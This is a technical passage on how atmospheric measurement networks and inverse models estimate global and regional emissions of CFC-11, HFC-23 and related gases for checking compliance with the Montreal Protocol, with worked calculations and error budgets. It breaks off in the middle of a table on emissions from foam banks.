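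To sample still older air, scientists drill into the firn on top of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. Firn is compacted snow that traps air between its grains. Firn samples extend the CFC-11 record back to the 1930s, before industry made the gas on a large scale. Chipperfield and colleagues report that the earliest samples contain no measurable CFC-11. This rules out volcanoes or any other major natural source, so no government can attribute an unexplained rise in the gas to nature.

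### Who runs the networks and who pays

ALE began nine years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and neither network has ever had a mandate to carry out inspections. Prinn and colleagues call AGAGE "an international research (not operational) endeavor". Its scientists review the measurements twice a year and aim to release them 12 to 18 months after taking them, with no strict deadline. They withhold data on a newly measured gas until a peer-reviewed paper has appeared. Governments must report their figures within nine months, so the public may see those figures before the atmospheric measurements.

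The US government runs NOAA's network, while the universities and national institutes in AGAGE each have their own funding. NASA has supported the stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, and the calibration work at Scripps. British and Australian public bodies share the costs of the Irish and Tasmanian stations, and Refrigerant Reclaim Australia, an industry scheme that collects used refrigerant, also contributes to the Tasmanian station, Cape Grim. Switzerland and Japan pay for their own stations.

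The networks are independent of the treaty but not of the governments that belong to it. In 2018, for example, AGAGE's public website did not carry data from the station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, or from the two Japanese stations. Researchers had to request the Shangdianzi data from a scientist at the China Meteorological Administration and the Japanese data from the national institute that held them.

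Dependence on the United States is a larger weakness. AGAGE and NOAA can catch each other's scientific errors, but both get much of their money from the US government, and AGAGE relies on NOAA to run the building that houses its station in American Samoa. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed deep cuts to NOAA and NASA for the 2026 budget year. NASA requested $3.9 billion for science, down 47 per cent from $7.3 billion in 2025. The Daily Climate's *Mauna Loa Observatory faces closure under Trump budget proposal* reports that the plan would have closed four monitoring stations, including the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, one of the five sites where NOAA measures CFC-11 hourly. In Mongabay's *Trump's budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025), Rick Spinrad, a former head of NOAA, called its Global Monitoring Laboratory the "gold standard" for analysing and calibrating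 such measurements.

Those were requests, and Congress decides what the agencies receive. Eos reported that a Senate committee approved a bill in March 2026 to expand NOAA's capabilities, but that in April the administration sought to cancel billions of dollars of science funding in the 2027 budget. NOAA's network was still working that autumn. In October the agency published global averages for 2025, which Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026) reproduced. In November, *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reported that staff at CIRES, the Colorado research institute that published it, were still helping to maintain NOAA's records of ozone-depleting gases.

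Monitoring stations that are operating in 2026 could still close. If one closes for three years, later funding cannot replace the missed measurements of plumes that passed it, and the few canisters of archived air would fill only part of the gap in the global record.

The parties to the treaty have relied on these networks for decades and have only recently begun to discuss paying for monitoring themselves. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) traces the change to the discovery in 2018 of unexpected CFC-11 emissions. In 2024 the parties extended a voluntary fund for ozone research to cover monitoring of controlled substances. They also asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for a few regional pilot projects. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, may manage those projects, but its role was still under discussion in June 2026.

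## Calculating global emissions from concentrations

Emissions of a gas can continue even while its concentration falls. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 1.9% of the world's CFC-11 every year. Without new emissions, the concentration would have fallen by about 4 ppt in 2015. It fell by only about 1 ppt, so new emissions must have replaced roughly three-quarters of the CFC-11 that sunlight destroyed.

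### One box

The simplest way to turn this reasoning into a number is to treat the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box holding G tonnes of a gas. Emissions (E) add to G, and chemical destruction removes some of it. The more gas there is, the more of it is destroyed, so scientists write the yearly loss as G divided by the gas's lifetime in years, τ:

change in G over the year = E − G/τ

Rearranged, this gives the emissions:

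E = change in G over the year + G/τ

If the amount of gas is shrinking, the first term is negative.

The formula works well for a gas whose amount changes little within a year. For shorter-lived gases, it is safer to reduce the calculated loss as the gas runs out during the year. *Impact of leakage during HFC-125 production on the increase in HCFC-123* (Western, Bourguet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related gas, HCFC-124, by multiplying the previous year's amount by e^(−1/τ) and adding the new emissions. For CFC-11, the two methods give losses within 1 per cent of each other. HCFC-123, a gas used in large chillers and fire extinguishers, has a lifetime of only 1.3 years. The simple formula would remove 77 per cent of the HCFC-123 present at the start of a year, while the exponential version removes 54 per cent.

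### From parts per trillion to tonnes

Stations measure concentrations, and the formula needs tonnes. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, a mole being a fixed number of molecules. One part per trillion of that is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of CFC-11 weighs 137.4 grams and a mole of HFC-23 weighs 70.0 grams, so:

1 ppt of CFC-11 = 1.77 × 10⁸ × 137.4 g ≈ 24,300 tonnes

1 ppt of HFC-23 = 1.77 × 10⁸ × 70.0 g ≈ 12,400 tonnes

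Chipperfield and colleagues round the amount of air up to 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles, which would raise both results by less than 2 per cent. Western and colleagues use about 24,260 tonnes per ppt for HCFC-124, which has almost the same molecular weight as CFC-11.

These conversions apply to the average concentration of the whole atmosphere, but the stations are on the ground. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so its concentration is lower there than in the air below. Because the lower atmosphere holds more than 80 per cent of all air and is well mixed from top to bottom, a modest correction to the surface average is enough. Concentrations of CFC-11 at the two poles differ by only about 1 per cent, so a few remote stations can represent the globe.

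### CFC-11, with two lifetimes

Around 2015 the surface concentration of CFC-11 was about 230 ppt and was falling by 1.1 ppt a year. If the average for the whole atmosphere was 220 ppt, the atmosphere held about 5.35 million tonnes of CFC-11 (220 ppt × 24,300 tonnes per ppt). With a lifetime of 52 years, CFC-11 was being lost at 102,800 tonnes a year. The amount in the air fell by only 26,700 tonnes a year (1.1 × 24,300), so emissions must have been 76,100 tonnes a year.

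The table repeats the calculation with a lifetime of 57.5 years. It also includes a year around 2010, when the whole-atmosphere average was about 230 ppt and the concentration was falling by 2 ppt a year.

| CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Lifetime 52 years | Lifetime 57.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| **About 2010:** loss | 107,500 | 97,200 |
| Change in the air | −48,600 | −48,600 |
| Emissions | 58,900 | 48,600 |
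| **About 2015:** loss | 102,800 | 93,000 |
| Change in the air | −26,700 | −26,700 |
| Emissions | 76,100 | 66,300 |
| **Increase in emissions** | **17,200** | **17,700** |

The longer lifetime lowers estimated emissions by about 10,000 tonnes in both years, but it changes the increase between them by only 500 tonnes. The lifetime affects only the loss term, and the total amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by just 4 per cent between 2010 and 2015. An error in the lifetime therefore shifts both estimates by nearly the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

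Estimates from the full models are similar. Assuming a lifetime of 52 years, average emissions for 2014–2017 were 80,000 tonnes a year based on NOAA's measurements and 74,000 based on AGAGE's. Chipperfield and colleagues report increases of 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes over the 2008–2012 average, depending on the network. The example's agreement with the higher figure is partly luck, since an error of 0.1 ppt a year in the rate of decline would change the result by 2,400 tonnes.

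Scientists cannot directly measure how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere, so they estimate its lifetime. Models combine laboratory measurements of how readily ultraviolet light splits the molecule with calculations of how much light reaches each part of the stratosphere and how quickly air passes through it. They give a lifetime of 55 years, plus or minus 4. Estimates that work backwards from atmospheric measurements give 53 years, plus or minus 15 per cent, and satellite observations give 45 years, plus or minus 25 per cent. The usual value of 52 years comes from a 2013 review by SPARC, an international research programme on the stratosphere, which put the possible range at 43 to 67 years.

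That range matters for the treaty because the same air measurements could show a large discrepancy with the leakage expected from old foam, or a much smaller one, depending on the lifetime used. In the example for 2015, a lifetime of 43 years gives emissions of 98,000 tonnes, and 67 years gives 53,000. Chipperfield and colleagues note that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's range of expected emissions agrees with the atmospheric estimate only until 2005 if the lifetime is 52 years, but until 2011 if it is 60. The divergence after 2012 remains in both cases.

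### HFC-23, where the lifetime hardly matters

HFC-23 lasts about 228 years and its concentration is still rising, so the calculation depends on different measurements. According to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, the average surface concentration in 2023 was 36.8 ppt, which was 0.97 ppt more than in 2022. So little HFC-23 breaks down anywhere that the surface value can stand for the whole atmosphere in a rough calculation:

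Growth: 0.97 × 12,400 ≈ 12,000 tonnes

Loss: 36.8 × 12,400 ÷ 228 ≈ 2,000 tonnes

Emissions: 12,000 + 2,000 = 14,000 tonnes

Montzka and colleagues, using a more detailed model, report 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700. In the simple calculation, about 86 per cent of the estimate comes from the measured growth. Lengthening the lifetime to 252 years, the same proportional increase as in the CFC-11 example, lowers the estimate by about 200 tonnes, or 1.4 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for CFC-11.

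Even if nothing destroyed HFC-23, producing the measured growth would have required emissions of 12,000 tonnes in 2023. A government that disputes the estimate would therefore have to challenge the measurements, because it would gain little by questioning the gas's lifetime.

As with CFC-11, scientists know the change much more precisely than the concentration. Montzka and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.9 ppt for the concentration in each year, but only 0.04 ppt for the difference between the years. Most of the larger uncertainty comes from the calibration scale, which both years share. If the scale makes every reading 2 per cent too high, the growth is also overstated by 2 per cent, and estimated emissions rise by about 280 tonnes.

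### From one box to twelve

Scientists use models with more boxes because emissions enter the air near the ground, mostly in the northern hemisphere, and take time to spread. The loss of CFCs also depends on how much of the gas has reached the stratosphere, so a model that tracks the stratosphere separately estimates that loss better.

NOAA estimates CFC-11 emissions with a three-box model, while AGAGE uses a twelve-box model. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) describes the AGAGE model in detail. The model divides the globe at the equator and at 30 degrees north and south into four bands containing equal masses of air. Each band has three layers, with boundaries at air pressures of 500 and 200 hectopascals, or very roughly 5.5 and 12 kilometres up. The model moves gas between neighbouring boxes at set rates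 and destroys some of it in each.

HFC-23 and other gases that contain hydrogen react with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that removes many pollutants from the lower atmosphere. Nobody can measure the world's hydroxyl directly, so modellers adjust the amount in their model until the model reproduces the observed changes in the concentration of methyl chloroform, an old solvent that hydroxyl also destroys.

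Scientists start with an assumed history of emissions. The model calculates the concentrations those emissions would have produced in each surface box, and the scientists compare these with the measured concentrations. They then adjust the emissions until the calculated and measured concentrations agree as well as their uncertainties allow. This method is called inverse modelling because it works back from concentrations to the emissions that caused them.

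Many histories of emissions can fit the measurements about equally well, particularly when readings are sparse. Scientists therefore add a prior, an estimate made before they use the measurements, and specify how far the result may depart from it. For HFC-23, Stanley and colleagues assumed that emissions would stay the same from year to year, give or take 2,700 tonnes. Even so, their estimates for 2016 to 2018 rose to a record 15,900 tonnes.

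If modellers used reported emissions as their prior and allowed only small departures, their result would partly repeat the government reports it was meant to check. Stanley and colleagues used an older emissions inventory in their prior only to decide how much leeway to allow. Western and colleagues relied on an inventory more directly. They took their starting values for HCFC-123 and HCFC-124 from projections published in 2004 and repeated the 2015 figure for every later year. Such a prior does little harm where measurements are plentiful, but it has more influence in the early years, which have only a few archived samples.

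The extra boxes do not greatly change the emissions estimate for a long-lived gas. For 2018, Stanley and colleagues measured an average of 31.1 ppt of HFC-23, growing by 1.1 ppt a year. The one-box formula gives emissions of 15,300 tonnes, within the 900-tonne margin around their own estimate. Chipperfield and colleagues found that three-box and twelve-box models also give similar results for gases such as CFC-11 if they use similar lifetimes.

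### What the difference between hemispheres adds

Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so if factories in the north release a gas steadily, its concentration stays slightly higher there than in the south. The difference grows when those emissions increase. For CFC-11, the difference grew from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017, then shrank to 2.1 ppt in 2019. Most of the additional gas must therefore have come from the northern hemisphere.

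The difference in concentration between the hemispheres is also a useful check because it barely depends on the gas's atmospheric lifetime. For HFC-23, this difference fell from 1.40 to 1.13 ppt between 2019 and 2023, or 19 per cent. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions in 2023 were 16 per cent below the 2018–2019 peak. They take the close match between the two records over the years as evidence that the changes in emissions are real and that most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere.

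This check is imperfect because the rate at which air crosses the equator varies from year to year and both calculations use data from the same instruments and calibration scales. The difference between the hemispheres is only 2 or 3 ppt, so an error of a few tenths of a ppt at one group of stations would matter.

### Stratospheric changes that look like emissions

Air rises into the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks again. By the time it returns, sunlight has destroyed some of its CFC-11, so the sinking air dilutes the CFC-11 below. If less of this depleted air sinks in one year, the surface concentration falls more slowly. In a box model that repeats the same air movements every year, as AGAGE's does, this slower fall appears as new emissions.

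The best-known cause is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of a little over two years in which winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly. According to work cited by Chipperfield and colleagues, it shifts estimates of annual changes in CFC-11 emissions up or down by 6,000 tonnes on average, and sometimes by as much as 10,000. Small changes in concentration can produce these large errors because 6,000 tonnes of CFC-11 is equivalent to only a quarter of a ppt.

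Researchers test for the effect with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere that use reconstructions of each year's actual winds. Because they set the emissions in the model, they can see how much the winds alone change the simulated surface concentrations. They can then calculate the false change in emissions that a box model would give and correct the real estimate by that amount. The models and wind reconstructions also have errors, so researchers studying CFC-11 used two of each.

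The rise in CFC-11 emissions announced in 2018 was estimated at 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, with a warning that air movements might account for as much as 40 to 60 per cent of it. A later analysis, which corrected for those movements and compared slightly different years, also found a rise of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 7,000. Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that the earlier warning was probably too pessimistic. Still, 13,000 is less than twice the new margin of error, which is one standard deviation. The global total alone would be fairly weak evidence, but the hemispheric difference and measurements near the source also indicate a rise. The fall between 2018 and 2019 was clearer, at 18,000 tonnes plus or minus 6,000, and it appears with or without the correction.

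Averaging over three to five years removes most of the effect of the oscillation, because the false increases and decreases cancel. It does not remove the effect of slower changes. After 2000 the stratospheric circulation shifted for about six years, possibly because of unusual sea temperatures in the tropics, and no climate model had predicted it. In models, global warming speeds up the circulation by 2 to 3 per cent a decade, but observations have not confirmed this. If the lifetime of CFC-11 shortened by 2.5 per cent, scientists who kept using the old value would underestimate emissions by about 2,600 tonnes a year.

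### The error budget

The table uses CFC-11 in about 2015. The calibration and lifetime figures follow from the worked example, and the others from Chipperfield and colleagues.

| Source of error | Effect on one year's emissions | Effect on the change between two multi-year averages |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration scale wrong by a constant 0.5% | About 400 tonnes | Less than 100 tonnes |
| Calibration scale drifting by 0.1% a year | About 5,600 tonnes | The same, if the drift began between the two periods; almost none if it was steady throughout |
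| Lifetime of 57.5 years instead of 52 | About 10,000 tonnes | About 500 tonnes |
| Winds in the stratosphere | Typically 6,000 tonnes, at most about 10,000 | Small, unless the circulation shifts for several years |
| Sampling and instrument noise | Generally less than the effect of the winds | About 3,000 tonnes for each network |

A constant error in the scale or the lifetime mainly affects the absolute level of emissions. Drifting standards and changing winds are a bigger problem for estimates of change, because they can create a false trend. Comparing the two networks can reveal drift, but not the effect of unusual winds, which alter the air that both sample.

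Sampling error arises because a few stations represent the whole planet. In the set that Stanley and colleagues used, two stations cover the northernmost of the four bands and one covers each of the others, so the northern tropics depend entirely on Barbados. This works better than it might seem because long-lived gases vary little in remote air. Still, the two networks gave estimates of 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes for the CFC-11 increase, which shows how much can depend on the choice of stations, instruments and standards.

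For CFC-11, most of the uncertainty in the level of emissions comes from the lifetime. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated 2018 emissions at 70,000 tonnes, plus or minus 4,000 if the lifetime is treated as known and 10,000 if it is not. The uncertainty can be much larger for less-studied gases. When Western and colleagues made the first estimate of global HCFC-123 emissions from air measurements, they assumed uncertainties of 20 per cent in both the lifetime and the calibration scale. Because the gas breaks down so quickly, nearly all of the estimate comes from the loss term, and an error in the lifetime carries over almost fully into the result.

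A country could secretly release 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year for two years without the release being noticed in the global total, because ordinary variations in the stratosphere produce false changes of that size. If the releases continued for five years, averaging would remove much of that variation, but 5,000 tonnes a year would still be close to the smallest amount either network could distinguish from its own errors.

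## Tracing emissions to a region

The 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year could go unnoticed in the global total, but on some days they might raise the concentration at a station a few hundred kilometres downwind by several ppt. Scientists combine these peaks with weather records to estimate how much each region emitted. This calculation, called a regional inversion, resembles the global one but tracks the movement of air over days instead of years.

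### Peaks and background

Suppose air from the open ocean reaches a station with 228 ppt of CFC-11, and air that has crossed an industrial region arrives with 236.4 ppt. The region added the difference, 8.4 ppt. Researchers can't measure the background level (the concentration without the region's emissions) on the polluted day, so they estimate it from cleaner air that arrives before and after.

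Inversion systems estimate the background concentration of a gas in different ways. Brunner, Arnold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of four inverse modelling systems applied to the estimation of HFC-125*, gave four systems the same measurements of European air from 2011. One system fitted a smooth curve through the readings and repeatedly discarded those far from it. Another took the lowest quarter of the readings in a moving 60-day window and subtracted what known sources would have contributed. The UK Met Office's system started with clean Atlantic air measured at Mace Head and adjusted for air entering Europe from other directions and heights.

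The choice of background can greatly change an emissions estimate. When one group replaced its own background with another group's somewhat lower one, its estimate of France's HFC-125 emissions rose from 787 to 1,709 tonnes, while its estimate for the UK rose by only 3 per cent. A background that is too low makes every reading look more polluted, and the calculation assigns the extra gas to the regions the air crossed.

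### Following the air backwards

A transport model shows where the polluted air came from. The usual models for these gases are NAME, from the UK Met Office, and FLEXPART, which research institutes in several countries run. For each measurement, the model places many imaginary particles at the station and moves them backwards in time, using archived winds and small random movements that represent turbulence. The groups in the 2011 comparison followed the particles for 5 to 19 days.

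A particle could have picked up gas from a city if it lingered near the ground there, but not if it crossed at high altitude. The model uses the time the particles spent near the ground in each place to calculate how much each tonne emitted there would raise the station's reading. The map of these sensitivities is called the measurement's footprint. Working backwards saves computing time because one run per measurement covers every possible source, whereas forward runs would have to simulate each source separately.

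The models usually ignore chemical loss. HFC-134a, for example, has a lifetime of 14 years, so only about 0.1 per cent breaks down in five days. Wind and mixing dilute a plume much faster, so a station's sensitivity to emissions falls steeply with distance. Chipperfield and colleagues put the useful range at about 1,000 kilometres from a station, depending on the weather.

Mountain stations are hard to model because the models smooth the terrain. Jungfraujoch is 3,573 metres up in the Swiss Alps, but the groups using FLEXPART released their particles at 3,000 metres. In NAME, a release at 3,000 metres made the station too sensitive to its surroundings, so the Met Office chose 3,906 metres. This brought NAME's footprints closer to FLEXPART's, but adjustments like this make the two models less independent than they might seem.

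### Solving for emissions

The footprints turn the problem into a set of linear equations:

y = Mx + ε

Here y is the list of measured peaks, x is the list of unknown emissions from each region, and M is a table of sensitivities with a row for each measurement and a column for each region. The last term, ε, covers errors from the instrument, the background and the transport model.

Take two regions, north and south, that emit n and s thousand tonnes a year. On Monday the wind blows mainly from the north, and each thousand tonnes a year adds 0.8 ppt if it comes from the north and 0.2 ppt if it comes from the south. On Tuesday the sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.6. The station records a peak of 8.4 ppt on Monday and 6.8 ppt on Tuesday. If there are no errors:

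0.8n + 0.2s = 8.4

0.1n + 0.6s = 6.8

Multiplying the second equation by 8 and subtracting the first gives 4.6s = 46, so the south emits 10,000 tonnes a year and the north 8,000. The calculation works only because the wind changed. If Tuesday's air had followed Monday's route, the two equations would have been the same, and many combinations of n and s would have fitted them.

A real inversion may use nearly 9,000 readings, which is what three stations produce in a year of three-hour averages, to estimate emissions from several hundred grid squares. No set of emissions fits all the readings exactly, and the air from some squares hardly ever reaches a station. As in the global calculation, researchers therefore add a prior, and they look for the emissions that minimise a cost function:

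J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (Mx − y)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Mx − y)

The prior is x_b. The matrix B holds its uncertainties and any correlations between the errors of different regions, and R holds the same information for the measurements. The superscripts T and −1 denote the matrix transpose and inverse. If all the errors are independent, the formula divides each discrepancy by its uncertainty, squares the results, adds them up and halves the total. The first term grows as the emissions depart from the prior, and the second grows as the predicted peaks, Mx, depart from the measured ones.

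Suppose the prior for each region is 6,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000, and the error in each peak is 1 ppt. The cost function becomes:

J = ½ [(n − 6)²/3² + (s − 6)²/3² + (0.8n + 0.2s − 8.4)²/1² + (0.1n + 0.6s − 6.8)²/1²]

It is smallest when the north emits 7,950 tonnes and the south 9,150. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | North (tonnes a year) | South (tonnes a year) |
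|---|---|---|
| Measurements alone, without errors | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Prior of 6,000 ± 3,000 | 7,950 | 9,150 |
| Prior of 6,000 ± 1,000 | 7,150 | 7,280 |
| Prior of 6,000 ± 3,000, no sensitivity to the south | 7,710 | 6,000 |

In the last row, air from the south never reaches the station. The peaks fall to the north's contribution, 6.4 and 0.8 ppt, and s appears only in the prior term, which is smallest when s = 6. The estimate for the south is therefore exactly the prior, and would have been 20,000 tonnes if the researchers had started with 20,000. On a map it would look like any other estimate. Readers can recognize the problem from the uncertainty, which is still 3,000 tonnes for the south but has fallen to about 1,100 for the north.

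Some researchers assume that errors in the prior estimates for neighbouring regions are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two priors, the estimate for the south would rise by about 850 tonnes, half as much as the north's, even though the station had received no air from the south. Two of the four systems that Brunner and colleagues compared used such correlations, over distances of 200 and 500 kilometres on land.

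Emissions estimates can fit the measurements well even when the footprints are wrong. If the transport model overstated every sensitivity in the example by a quarter, the equations would give 6,400 and 8,000 tonnes, and those emissions would reproduce both peaks exactly. Modellers allow for such errors in R. Single readings of HFC-134a were precise to between 0.2 and 0.5 ppt, but at Mace Head the four systems assumed average errors of 1.2 to 3.4 ppt, mostly because of the transport models.

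### Scaling from another gas

The tracer-ratio method avoids transport models altogether. If two gases come from the same places, the wind dilutes them equally, so the ratio of their peaks shows the ratio of their emissions:

emissions of gas = emissions of reference gas × (peak of gas ÷ peak of reference) × (molecular weight of gas ÷ molecular weight of reference)

Suppose a region emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon monoxide a year, and its polluted air contains an extra 10 ppt of HFC-134a for every extra 100,000 ppt of carbon monoxide. The molecular weight of HFC-134a is 102 and that of carbon monoxide is 28, so the region emits about 73 tonnes of HFC-134a a year.

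Rust, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Swiss halocarbon emissions for 2019 to 2020 assessed from regional atmospheric observations*, used carbon monoxide in this way, alongside a Bayesian inversion. Their year of measurements came from a tall tower at Beromünster, on the densely populated Swiss Plateau. They estimated Swiss emissions of HFC-125 at 100 ± 34 tonnes a year, which agreed with the national inventory. Their estimate for HFC-134a, 280 ± 89 tonnes a year, was more than 30 per cent below the inventory, but its margin of error was also about 30 per cent.

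The method suits refrigerants, which leak wherever people live and drive. It fails for a chemical plant that releases HFC-23 but little carbon monoxide, because the ratio of the two gases depends on whether the wind has crossed the plant, a motorway or both. Wood stoves can also change the ratio from season to season. Over long distances, chemical reactions in the air create and destroy carbon monoxide, so its peaks no longer reflect emissions alone.

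The carbon monoxide figure used in checking compliance usually comes from a government inventory, and if it is 20 per cent too high, so is the estimate for the other gas. Researchers can avoid this error by releasing a reference gas themselves. One team did so beside a Teflon factory in the Netherlands to measure its HFC-23 emissions, according to AlphaGalileo's *Novel measuring method for gas emissions*.

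### Comparing models with each other

European governments report their HFC emissions under the UN climate convention, so researchers can compare their own estimates with those reports. Brunner and colleagues used measurements from Mace Head, Jungfraujoch and Monte Cimone in Italy, and gave all four systems the same prior. They then repeated the calculation with a flat prior, which spread emissions evenly over the land. The table shows HFC-125 emissions in 2011, in tonnes.

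| Country | Reported | Lowest of four estimates | Median | Highest | Median with flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1,061 | 702 | 785 | 918 | 694 |
| France | 1,234 | 787 | 1,057 | 1,483 | 1,172 |
| Italy | 1,169 | 1,021 | 1,125 | 2,138 | 1,209 |
| Germany | 548 | 721 | 1,331 | 2,078 | 1,301 |
| Spain and Portugal | 390 | 1,076 | 1,909 | 2,849 | 2,820 |

For Germany, one system gave 2,078 ± 22 tonnes and another gave 721 ± 196 tonnes. At least one of those margins was far too small. A system calculates its margin from the errors its users assume, so the margin does not cover a poor choice of background or a fault in the transport model.

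The median for Germany hardly changed with the flat prior, which suggests that the estimate came mainly from the measurements. The median for Spain and Portugal rose by almost half, so the measurements were not enough to establish how much the two countries emitted. They still showed that the reported figure was too low, because even the lowest estimate was nearly three times as high. A faulty transport model would probably have distorted the estimates for HFC-134a too, since both gases travel in the same air, but those estimates broadly matched the two countries' reports.

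In eastern Europe, which the three stations could barely detect, the median stayed close to whichever prior the researchers used.

A larger comparison, *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models* (De Longueville, Melo and colleagues, June 2026), combined NAME and FLEXPART with three inversion systems and used up to eleven stations. The six combinations agreed better than the systems had in 2017, particularly in recent years, when there were more stations. For HFC-134a from north-western Europe, the margin of error was about 9 per cent with NAME and 7 per cent with FLEXPART.

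Even so, the estimates depended on the transport model. Averaged over the three inversion systems, the region's HFC emissions in 2023 were estimated to be equivalent to 28.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (±1.6 million) with NAME and 25.4 million (±1.0 million) with FLEXPART. Governments reported 25.7 million, which is close to the FLEXPART estimate but 11 per cent below the NAME estimate. A 10 per cent discrepancy is therefore not reasonable grounds for accusing a government of misreporting.

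As in the global calculation, changes over time are more reliable, because a model that overstates every sensitivity by the same proportion still gives the right percentage change. The NAME estimates fell by 28 per cent between 2016 and 2023, while reported emissions fell by 43 per cent. A constant transport error cannot explain that difference, although stations added during those years might account for some of it.

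Researchers now normally use several models as a precaution. Chipperfield and colleagues report that four groups worked separately with two transport models to trace new CFC-11 emissions to eastern China.

### Testing models with known releases

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are accurate if they share a mistake. Scientists can test a transport model directly by releasing a harmless gas that is almost absent from the air, measuring it downwind and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

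In the autumn of 1983, a North American team released a tracer gas for three hours at a time from Dayton, Ohio, and Sudbury, Ontario. Selvaratnam, Webster and Thomson describe another experiment in early 1987, with releases from Montana and Minnesota. European scientists made two releases in October and November 1994 and measured the gas at 168 stations and from three aircraft. Straume's *Model Evaluation Using Ensemble Forecasts And The ETEX Databank* reports that they compared the measurements with forecasts from 28 models.

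*Validation of the lagrangian particle dispersion model FLEXPART* (Stohl, Hittenberger and Wotawa, 1998) tested FLEXPART against all three experiments. *Validation of the atmospheric dispersion model NAME against long-range tracer release experiments* (Selvaratnam, Thomson and Webster, 2023) examined how NAME's performance depended on the weather data and the treatment of turbulence.

These experiments helped modellers improve their programs, but they covered only a few places and weather patterns. Brunner and colleagues considered them too sparse to assess inversion systems overall, and knew of no source with emissions certain enough to serve as a benchmark. Radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, had once seemed suitable, but its emissions turned out to vary more than scientists had thought.

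A dispute over the UK's HFC-134a emissions provides a less formal test. Brunner and colleagues estimated that the UK had reported about twice its actual emissions for 2011, partly because its inventory assumed that car air conditioners leaked faster than they did. The UK later adopted a more detailed model of its refrigeration market and revised its figures downwards. For 2016, De Longueville and colleagues used NAME to estimate emissions equivalent to 4.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the revised inventory gives 4.2 million. This agreement is good evidence that the atmospheric estimates had been more accurate, though the evidence is weaker if officials had those estimates in mind when they revised the inventory.

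### How finely a source can be placed

According to Chipperfield and colleagues, regional inversions can usually distinguish sources tens to hundreds of kilometres apart if a station is near enough. The maps may look more precise. In the 2011 comparison, some systems used grid squares about ten kilometres wide near the stations and merged squares further away, where the measurements contained less information.

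Merged grid squares can put emissions in the wrong country. One system placed Copenhagen in a large square that also covered much of southern Sweden, so it started with 32 tonnes of HFC-125 for Denmark. The Met Office system, whose grid followed national borders, started with 120 tonnes from the same inventory. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg are similarly difficult because they are small and have high emissions for their size. De Longueville and colleagues treat the three as a single region, but their estimates still have large uncertainties.

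De Longueville and colleagues also tested how much the map depends on the stations by recalculating the 2024 emissions without the four newest ones. Emissions around Naples became less distinct, and those around Vienna blurred into the surrounding area. The Po Valley in northern Italy looked much the same, because Monte Cimone and Jungfraujoch already covered it well. Adding stations can make a source seem to appear or grow when only the resolution has improved. The researchers suspect this may have happened near Lyon, where the map shows rising emissions of gases that were declining in the region as a whole.

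Tracing emissions to a particular factory usually requires information about industry as well as atmospheric measurements. Swiss researchers traced HFC-23 at Jungfraujoch mainly to a plant west of Milan, according to analytica-world's *Sketchy emission reports revealed by Empa measurements at Jungfraujoch*. The plant was an obvious candidate because it was Italy's only HCFC-22 factory. If there had been five such plants within 100 kilometres, the same measurements might not have shown which was responsible.

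Irregular releases are even harder to locate. The inversions by De Longueville and colleagues assume constant emissions within each year, but a plant may release most of its HFC-23 in a few short episodes. If the wind carries those plumes away from the stations, the annual estimate will be too low. The calculation may also treat a brief release as a continuous one if its plume reaches a station.

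Regional estimates also cover only part of the world's emissions. Researchers traced 28 per cent of global CFC-12 emissions in 2011–2020 to China, but 63 per cent were not traced to any region, according to Russell (2024).

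## Gases stored in foams and equipment

A refrigerator from 1985 can leak CFC-12 today without anyone breaking the treaty. In the 1970s, most CFCs went into sprays, solvents and soft foams and reached the air almost at once. As those uses ended, manufacturers put the gases into products that hold them. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, estimate that in the 1990s up to 90 per cent of new CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into the bank, the stock of gas held in such products.

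Investigators have to estimate how much gas leaks lawfully from old foams and equipment before they can infer a breach. If the world emitted 60,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year and these products should have leaked 40,000, only the other 20,000 need explaining.

### The bank model

Two equations describe the bank:

Next year's bank = this year's bank × (1 − r) + new production × (1 − d)

This year's emissions = this year's bank × r + new production × d

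Here r is the share of the bank that leaks each year, and d is the share of new production that escapes while factories make the gas and put it into products.

If a bank of one million tonnes leaks 4 per cent a year and there is no new production, it emits 40,000 tonnes in the first year. That leaves 960,000 tonnes, so it emits 38,400 tonnes in the second. Annual emissions take 17 years to halve.

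The table assumes that secret factories start making 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year for insulating foam and close after five years. It also assumes that 25 per cent of the CFC-11 escapes during production and installation, the low end of the 25 to 45 per cent range that Chipperfield and colleagues report.

| Year | Leakage from the old bank (tonnes) | Emissions from undeclared production (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
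|---|---|---|---|
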